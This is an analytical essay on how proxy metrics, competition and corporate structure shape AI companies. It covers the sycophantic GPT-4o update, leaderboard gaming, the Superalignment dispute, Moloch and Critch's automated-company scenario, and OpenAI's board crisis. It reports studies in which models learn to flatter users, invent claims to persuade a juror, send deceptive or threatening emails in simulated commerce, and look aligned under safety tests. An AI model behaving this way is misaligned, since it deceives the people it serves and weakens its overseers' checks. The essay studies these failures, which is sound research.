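
*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives instructions to a robot. Its example is a social media feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100.

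Suppose the feed starts with invented values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which total 16. The designer tells the software to raise only the first two, revenue and engagement quality. The total rises to its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. The software then continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is now about 14, lower than at the start, although the sum of the two measured values has risen from 2 to about 14.

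Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something of value can eventually make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Resources must be limited, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another. Changing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which is usually the case when each good thing matters less as there is more of it. At least one omitted thing must be able to get bad enough to produce such an outcome. Finally, the optimiser must keep raising the proxy towards its maximum, with nobody changing its instructions.

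Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing a robot's proxy objective can produce steady improvement if the person always chooses the things that matter most at that moment. The robot must also not waste resources, must change the world slowly compared with how quickly people react, and must not hinder them from changing its instructions. These conditions are a fairly good test for companies too. The last is the least realistic for a company, which has managers who can change its goals.

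El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. In their analysis, which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If such differences are common enough, a search for the highest score tends to find cases where the score is very wrong.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has extended the strong form of Goodhart's law to institutions. In machine learning, a model that trains for too long on a proxy often gets worse at the real task after first getting better. He argues that the same thing happens with schools that teach to the test and scientists who are paid per publication, and that becoming more efficient at the proxy makes the harm greater. One of his remedies comes from machine learning, where developers watch a separate measure of performance and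 stop training when it starts to fall. His institutional examples are analogies, and he doesn't measure the effect in any institution, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can identify in advance the point where optimising a proxy becomes harmful. Their argument is about AI models, but a company that raises its growth target each year has no obvious way of identifying that point either.

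Revenue raises a special difficulty because it does help an AI company pursue its mission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small reward for a useful intermediate step can stop an AI from pursuing the goal. In its central example, reaching the goal brings a large reward followed by a very long wait, while staying at the intermediate step brings a twentieth of that reward every turn. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 turns, going for the goal yields an average of about 0.1 per turn and staying yields 5, so the AI never leaves the intermediate step. By analogy, a company that needs revenue to fund a distant mission may start treating each quarter's revenue as the goal. Unlike the AI in the example, though, a company's staff can remember what the money was for.

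### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The clearest evidence of Goodhart's law inside an AI company comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised users extravagantly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ("Sycophancy" is the field's word for telling users what they want to hear.)

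User approval influenced the update twice, first in training, when OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The second time was when OpenAI chose which version to release. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model liked it. The model also did well on the company's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

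The evidence so far comes from the company itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Four employees said that users given the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that tracking usage had been controversial when it began in 2023, because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used their work.

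The objections came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found that HH was too quick to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Perhaps the formal record of the tests never used the word. Both accounts agree that people whose job was to notice such problems noticed one, and that OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to their judgement.

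OpenAI changed the model's instructions within three days of starting the release and then withdrew the update. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy, though a user who has become dependent on a chatbot may also report long-term satisfaction.

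Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour for ChatGPT to avoid, but it did not measure it, so it had no figure to compare with the rate at which users returned.

### The version OpenAI went back to

The model that replaced the update was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, although Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less flattering model.

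The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while using ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have had the same problems without a chatbot.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the result is still a reason to doubt that more frequent use means users are better off, at least among the heaviest users. A company that judges its product by return rate counts all of those users as successes.

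Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". As early as 2020, she found that the company's models sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. This is a former employee's account of an internal argument, which centred on the companion app Replika. Some of her colleagues argued at the time that adults should be free to use such chatbots as they liked, but OpenAI parted with Replika and changed its usage rules.

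### Climbing the rankings

AI companies also compete for places in public rankings. One of the best known is LM Arena, where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. After Google released a strong model in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo (Goldman, 2025). He argued in the memo that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like" LM Arena, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

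A company can want a high rank on LM Arena without gaming the ranking, but the ranking measures what people prefer at a glance, which was also the trouble with the April update. GPT-4o's late March update, which appears to be the version called GG, reached second place (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive soon called that model too sycophantic.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of daily comparisons of this kind made by ChatGPT's users. People involved said that early versions trained heavily on these signals had improved little in science or reasoning, according to a passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. If so, the training raised the model's popularity without making it much more capable.

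Meta provides a clearer case of gaming. In April 2025 it advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LM Arena, but it had entered an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked around 32nd. LM Arena said that Meta should have been clearer about which version it had entered, and changed its own rules. Meta denied training its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had left Meta after serving as its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He had not led the Llama 4 work.

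A company can also raise its score without tuning anything, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LM Arena before the launch of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and the chance errors in their scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The company would therefore tend to look better than a rival that entered one equally good model, even if nobody cheated in any single test. LM Arena disputed parts of the study, including its account of how much private testing helps.

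### Shares, deadlines and computing power

Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, which gain value when investors expect more growth. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Shares also give employees some reason to be cautious, since a disaster that ruined the company would make them worthless. But an employee who sells next year has less at stake in what happens in five years, and the share price doesn't reflect harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much these incentives influence decisions.

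The evidence about candour is more direct. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Altman confirmed that the documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it. The company dropped the provision. While Kerr's managers discouraged candour by rewarding good news, OpenAI did so by threatening to penalise criticism, though only by people who were leaving.

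Deadlines are easy to measure. According to people who spoke to the *Washington Post* in 2024, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for the first version of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and invited staff to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. Unlike the launch date, which is on record, the pressure on the testers is known mainly from anonymous accounts.

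A protected budget can keep measurable work from crowding out the rest. OpenAI promised one in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

That wording promised less than a fifth of everything OpenAI would later own. If 20 of 100 units were set aside and the company's total then doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The promise also didn't specify how much the team would get in any given year, so outsiders couldn't check it.

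About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received anything near the promised amount of computing power, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that month that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team within days of his resignation, before Fortune's report appeared, and moved its remaining members to other groups. The promise and the team's dissolution are documented, but the evidence for the shortage comes from people who were there, including Leike, and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter.

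The multitask model can explain why the promise was broken even if it was made in good faith. A chip that serves customers brings in money this month, and a chip that trains the next model helps keep a launch on schedule. The benefit of research on controlling future AI is much harder to show. A manager who considers each request for chips separately could turn down nearly all the requests from that research for good reasons, and so break the promise.

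### When companies replaced a bad measure

Any comparison between companies and badly specified AI has to allow for people's ability to notice a misleading measure and replace it, since a model in training can't change its own reward. In the cases above, companies did correct some of their mistakes, but usually after outsiders had complained.

| What went wrong | What prompted a change | What changed |
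|---|---|---|
| User ratings and A/B tests favoured a flattering model | Public ridicule within days of the release | OpenAI withdrew the update and added tests for sycophancy |
| The earlier version was also too flattering | Months of troubling reports, together with OpenAI's own research | GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025 |
| Meta entered a special version in a ranking | Outsiders compared it with the released model | LM Arena changed its rules |
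| Exit documents tied shares to silence | A news report | OpenAI dropped the provision |
| The Superalignment team lacked computing power | The resignations of its two leaders | OpenAI dissolved the team |

The April update was the easiest to correct because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model and OpenAI had an older version ready. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, people could react faster than the damage spread. Harm that builds up over months of private conversations is much harder to see. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress that spring, so it depended on emails from users, outside researchers and journalists to learn of such harm.

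OpenAI's users also made correction harder. Some complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. They objected partly to the newer model's safeguards, some of which discouraged the attachments they had formed. GPT-4o had succeeded by making people feel understood, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to the users who defended it.

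OpenAI also kept the measure that had favoured the flattering update. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company missed its target of one billion weekly users by the same date, as well as several monthly sales targets in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

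OpenAI's spokesperson defends the return rate as a sign that users find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to, and for most users that is probably true. Keeping such a target can be reasonable if other tests can block a bad release. The multitask model suggests that the time to watch is when those tests conflict with the target and the target is about to be missed. In April 2025 the testers had only their opinion to set against the product team's data. OpenAI has since given the testers' side some data too, and promised that their objections can stop a launch. Keeping that promise will matter most when a rival is gaining users, as one was when Turley issued his message.

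## How competition selects companies and products

A company that delays a launch because its testers are worried may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. If this keeps happening, hasty companies make up more of the industry, so the industry as a whole gets hastier even if no manager changes their mind. This is *selection*, in which whatever brings in resources spreads at the expense of whatever doesn't, even if nobody intends or notices the result.

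Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that most economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms can't really do this, because nobody can foresee which choice will earn the most. Economists can still predict which kinds of firm will survive. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving would be on that road, and an observer might think they had planned well. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, without any traveller changing course.

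In Alchian's account, firms survive by making a profit, which is much easier than making the largest possible profit. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, even if all of them perform poorly. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, and each pair stops when the first winner loses the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started.

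According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists treat it as a defence of profit maximisation. Alchian's own claim was weaker than the mainstream reading.

### A careful company and a fast one

Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. The careful one grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and the fast one by a factor of 2. After *t* years the fast company is (2/1.5)ᵗ times as large as the careful one. After five years it has grown 32-fold and the careful company 7.6-fold, so the fast one accounts for about 81% of their combined size. Their combined annual growth also rises, from a factor of 1.75 in the first year to 1.90 in the sixth, though neither company has changed its behaviour.

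The careful company now has much less influence over how the industry develops, even though it hasn't failed and its owners may be delighted. How much influence it loses depends on how much caution slows its growth. If caution had reduced its growth factor only to 1.95, it would still hold 47% after five years.

Competition can select among companies in this way only if they differ in some trait, each keeps its trait long enough to matter, and the trait affects how well they survive or grow. It is doubtful that a handful of heavily funded AI companies meets all three conditions.

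They do seem to differ. Casper, for one, thought Anthropic put more weight on safety than its rivals. But with so few companies, luck can easily hide the effect of any trait. Suppose that in a typical year luck multiplies or divides each company's growth factor by about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in its logarithm). The careful company in the example would then be the larger one after five years about 18% of the time. Among thousands of such pairs, the fast companies would almost certainly grow more overall, but there is only one AI industry.

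Traits persist less reliably in companies than in animals, because a company can rewrite its policies in an afternoon, while an animal can't change its genes. Alchian allowed for this by treating imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity and innovation as the counterpart of mutation. Imitation can spread a trait much faster than the failure of competitors can, as when other companies built reasoning models after OpenAI introduced them. A careful company that sees its rival pulling ahead may give up its caution to move faster. Companies can copy restraint too, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they are most likely to copy what appears to be working.

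In Alchian's account, firms that lose money don't survive, but AI companies can lose money for years while investors, or in Google's case advertising profits, cover the losses. For now, investors do much of the selecting, and they judge companies by expected profits rather than past ones.

The theory fits products better than companies. A developer can test dozens of versions of a model in a few weeks and keep the one users prefer, as Meta did on LM Arena and OpenAI did when it chose the flattering version of GPT-4o. The versions differ, each behaves consistently during the test, and the developer discards the ones users like less.

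### Moloch

The best-known pessimistic account of such competition is Alexander's long blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander uses the demon to explain who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. According to the excerpts in *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander writes about the system as if it were an agent in order to show how far it is from being one.

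In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, people compete for one thing, and some of them find that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed. In one example, coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers sick. The customers don't know about it and the government hasn't yet banned it, so the growers use it.

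In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz lists four ways out of such traps that Alexander identified. Competitors may have resources to spare, so that nobody has to sacrifice everything to survive. Cruelty or carelessness may be physically inefficient. The competition may be for something people want anyway, or competitors may coordinate. Alexander expects only coordination to last as technology improves.

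Mowshowitz replies that the world mostly doesn't look like this. Growers don't keep poisoning the coffee, most workers earn more than the minimum wage, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. The related post *Perfect Competition* accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except what people compete for, but concludes that real competition must be imperfect because so much of value remains. However, Mowshowitz doesn't expect the defences that protect this value to work against an extremely powerful optimiser such as artificial general intelligence.

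Perfect competition requires many sellers of identical products, free entry and fully informed buyers. The AI industry has few sellers, its products differ, and entry costs billions of dollars. This should leave the companies some room to spend money on safety. But another departure from perfect competition, poorly informed buyers, exposes people to harm. The coffee growers could poison their customers only because the customers did not know about it. Users of chatbots are often in a similar position, since someone who enjoys a model's praise may have no idea that it is giving bad advice.

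Another reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander's conclusion depends on people being completely selfish, and that it changes if they are only 95% selfish. That little generosity may be enough to change what people do when a small sacrifice would help others a lot, but a slightly generous company won't give up a quarter of its growth to be cautious.

### Critch and Christiano on automated companies

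Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to a future in which AI runs most companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

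In Critch's main story, companies adopt AI software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and produce enormous quantities of cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Critch retells the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and again with banks and regulators that try harder to adapt, and both versions end the same way.

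Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which works as a control loop. When one company slows down, others take over its part of the work, so aligning or shutting down a single company would not be enough. He also recommends reducing the pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. If an AI chief executive really served its shareholders, it would warn the board where things were heading, and it would not use the company's resources in ways that killed the shareholders. Christiano also thought that looking after humans would cost too little for competition to eliminate the companies that did it. He compared a group that saves 95% of its income with a world that saves 99% on average, and estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall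 by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

Critch answered that the misalignment would come from the competition. At first the AI executive would meet its board regularly to check that it was doing what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to hold fewer of them. Every board would want the others to stop cutting back, but none would stop first. In the same discussion, he estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing cultures would give up control in this way until humanity died out.

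Much of the disagreement, as another participant suggested, is about how much work those checks take. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, a company that does so is like the one that grows by 1.95 a year, and better alignment methods could solve most of the problem. If checking a system takes as much work as building it, the company is more like the one that grows by 1.5. Christiano's side can also reply that, however much work the checks take, a few powerful governments could stop the process if their own AI advisers honestly warned them that it would kill everyone, since they have so far avoided nuclear war with less warning.

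### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

Some writers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, make a similar claim about today's AI companies. They argue that building the best models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology firms and investors can pay for. In their view, these funders won't risk billions on a model that its developer might refuse to release for altruistic reasons, so even a company that cares deeply about safety must behave like a profit-maximiser or lose its funding to a competitor.

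The argument explains why good intentions might not be enough, but Alchian's theory doesn't support its conclusion. A company can survive without maximizing profit if it does well enough against its actual rivals. How much profit it can sacrifice depends on how close those rivals are and how patient its funders are.

Investors have also funded companies that limited investors' claims on profit. OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft while it had a cap on investors' returns, and Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation. Some investors may share a company's mission, and others may think a cautious company will be worth more in the end. Defenders of the argument can reply that OpenAI has since removed the cap, and that a promise to put the mission first doesn't reduce investors' returns until the company acts on it.

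Anthropic is the most obvious test of the argument that competition favours companies that put profit ahead of safety. Its sales have grown so fast that its reputation for caution clearly hasn't driven customers away. But this would be strong evidence against the argument only if the company had also given up a good deal of profit for safety. Outsiders can't distinguish a mission-driven company that has never had to make an expensive choice from a profit-maximiser with good public relations.

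Customers can reward some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak its data. An accident could also drive away a company's investors and bring in regulators. Staff can reward safety too, because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose whom to work for. These rewards are weakest for preventing harms that fall on outsiders or take years to appear. Customers can also push against safety, as they did when they persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

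### Training models to win over an audience

The most direct experimental evidence on selection concerns models rather than companies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

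OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 invented people. Each read two messages about the same item, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on these reactions in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate only the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. This could teach it which parts of a pitch worked.

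El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version, so a score of 50% would mean no improvement. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of the comparisons in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%, respectively. They then used another model, GPT-4o, to identify deceptive or harmful messages. The table gives the percentage flagged before and after training with text feedback.

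| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

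The paper's summary makes the results look tidier than they are by pairing figures from different training methods. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama's gain of 6.3 percentage points came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, which produced a gain of 5.9 points. For elections, the summary pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The "sales" are choices between two pitches, so they don't measure how many more products a company would sell.

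Some of the increases are tiny in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40%, but only from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 13, which could easily be chance. The near-tripling of its disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29% while its posts became more popular, so greater audience approval doesn't always come with less honesty.

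The use of simulated audiences is a weakness of the study, and El and Zou checked it in two ways. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This supports the simulation of buyers' tastes, but it doesn't show that people liked the misleading parts. They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, and popularity still rose. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real voters and customers can also look things up and punish dishonesty, which these audiences couldn't do.

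The experiment also involves less competition than the paper's title suggests. During training, both messages came from the same model, and no rival company was involved. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' choices could get the same result. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to do such training and makes it harder to stop.

### Persuasion and profit in 2026

A later experiment removed rivalry and found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played a prosecutor, with no defence lawyer opposing it, and had to convince a juror played by another model. The prosecutor had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so a judging model could check whether it had invented anything.

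Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for changing the juror's mind. The smaller of the two main models raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also made up more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks it hadn't been trained on.

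Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to persuade the juror, but so did misrepresentation and pressure, and the reward didn't distinguish the honest methods from the others. Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate, because training also made the models worse at recognising false claims. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of honesty and persuasion by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct. A developer can therefore change what it selects for, although it may have to accept a less persuasive product.

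*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't mention honesty or deception. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. A model was more likely to send such an email when its stock was low or when it had just received one.

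In a separate test, where each model ran a business alone, the models that earned the most were not noticeably more or less likely to misbehave. This is some evidence against the idea that customers who choose the most capable model will end up with the most dishonest one, but it doesn't show whether a given model would have earned more by lying more. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), strong models without extended reasoning won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they lied more but won 66% of the time. Selection by profit might therefore favour models that lie moderately over models that lie constantly.

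Developers also use their own safety tests to select models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) examines what happens when they use the results to choose which models to build the next generation from. As Goodhart's law suggests, the more weight developers give to such a test, the more they may favour models that have only learned to look aligned.

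## Boards, charters and investors: who can correct a company

Because customers and investors can reward haste, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each looked for a legal arrangement that would allow someone to put the company's mission ahead of profit. In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also sue directors who neglect their interests. Most shareholders want returns, so an arrangement that protects a mission must limit their power or change the directors' duties to them.

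### Charities, caps and benefit corporations

OpenAI began as a charity, which has no shareholders. A charity's directors usually choose their own successors. They must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. The people the charity is supposed to help, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, generally can't sue.

In 2019 OpenAI added a "capped-profit" business under the charity's control. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the charity would get the rest. The cap did little to weaken the pressure for growth before investors reached it, since an investor whose stake had grown tenfold still wanted it to grow further. It mainly determined who would get the money if artificial general intelligence made the company extremely profitable. A separate rule put the charity's board in charge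 of the business and gave investors no vote. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

A public benefit corporation's shareholders normally elect its directors, and Delaware law gives the directors a lot of discretion in balancing profit against the public purpose. If the directors are informed and have no personal stake in a decision, a court will generally uphold it unless no sensible person would have approved it.

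A company's legal form can affect whether its directors may refuse a very high offer to buy it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest and refused, though they would also have been free to accept, because the law allows directors to put the public first but rarely requires it.

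When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that it would set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology, but it never published the members' names. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure similar to a charity's. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google owned the company throughout and could replace its directors.

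| Arrangement | Who chooses and removes the directors | What it must disclose | Who can sue over the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Usually the directors themselves | A yearly tax return that anyone can read | The attorney general; donors in limited cases |
| Capped-profit business under a charity | The charity's board | Whatever its contracts with investors require | The attorney general, over the charity's conduct |
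| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless its charter gives the power to others | A report to shareholders every two years, which nobody outside has to check | Shareholders who together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
| Anthropic since it went public | A trust chooses most of them and the founders normally choose the rest | The same report, plus a listed company's public filings | The same shareholders |
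| DeepMind under Google | Google | A British company's yearly accounts | Probably nobody outside the original deal |

The $2 million threshold is low for a company of Anthropic's size. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), it comes to about 22,500 shares. A pension fund could easily bring such a case. A person injured by one of Anthropic's models might be able to sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to balance the public's interests against profit.

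### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board tested the charity's control in 2023. It had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

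Nobody had the legal power to outvote the four directors. But the directors gave staff and investors almost no details of what Altman had done. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed them to take him back. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

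On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

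The staff had no vote, but OpenAI couldn't build models without them, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft had no vote either, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work by hiring OpenAI's staff. The investors could withhold money. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees had a large financial reason to want him back.

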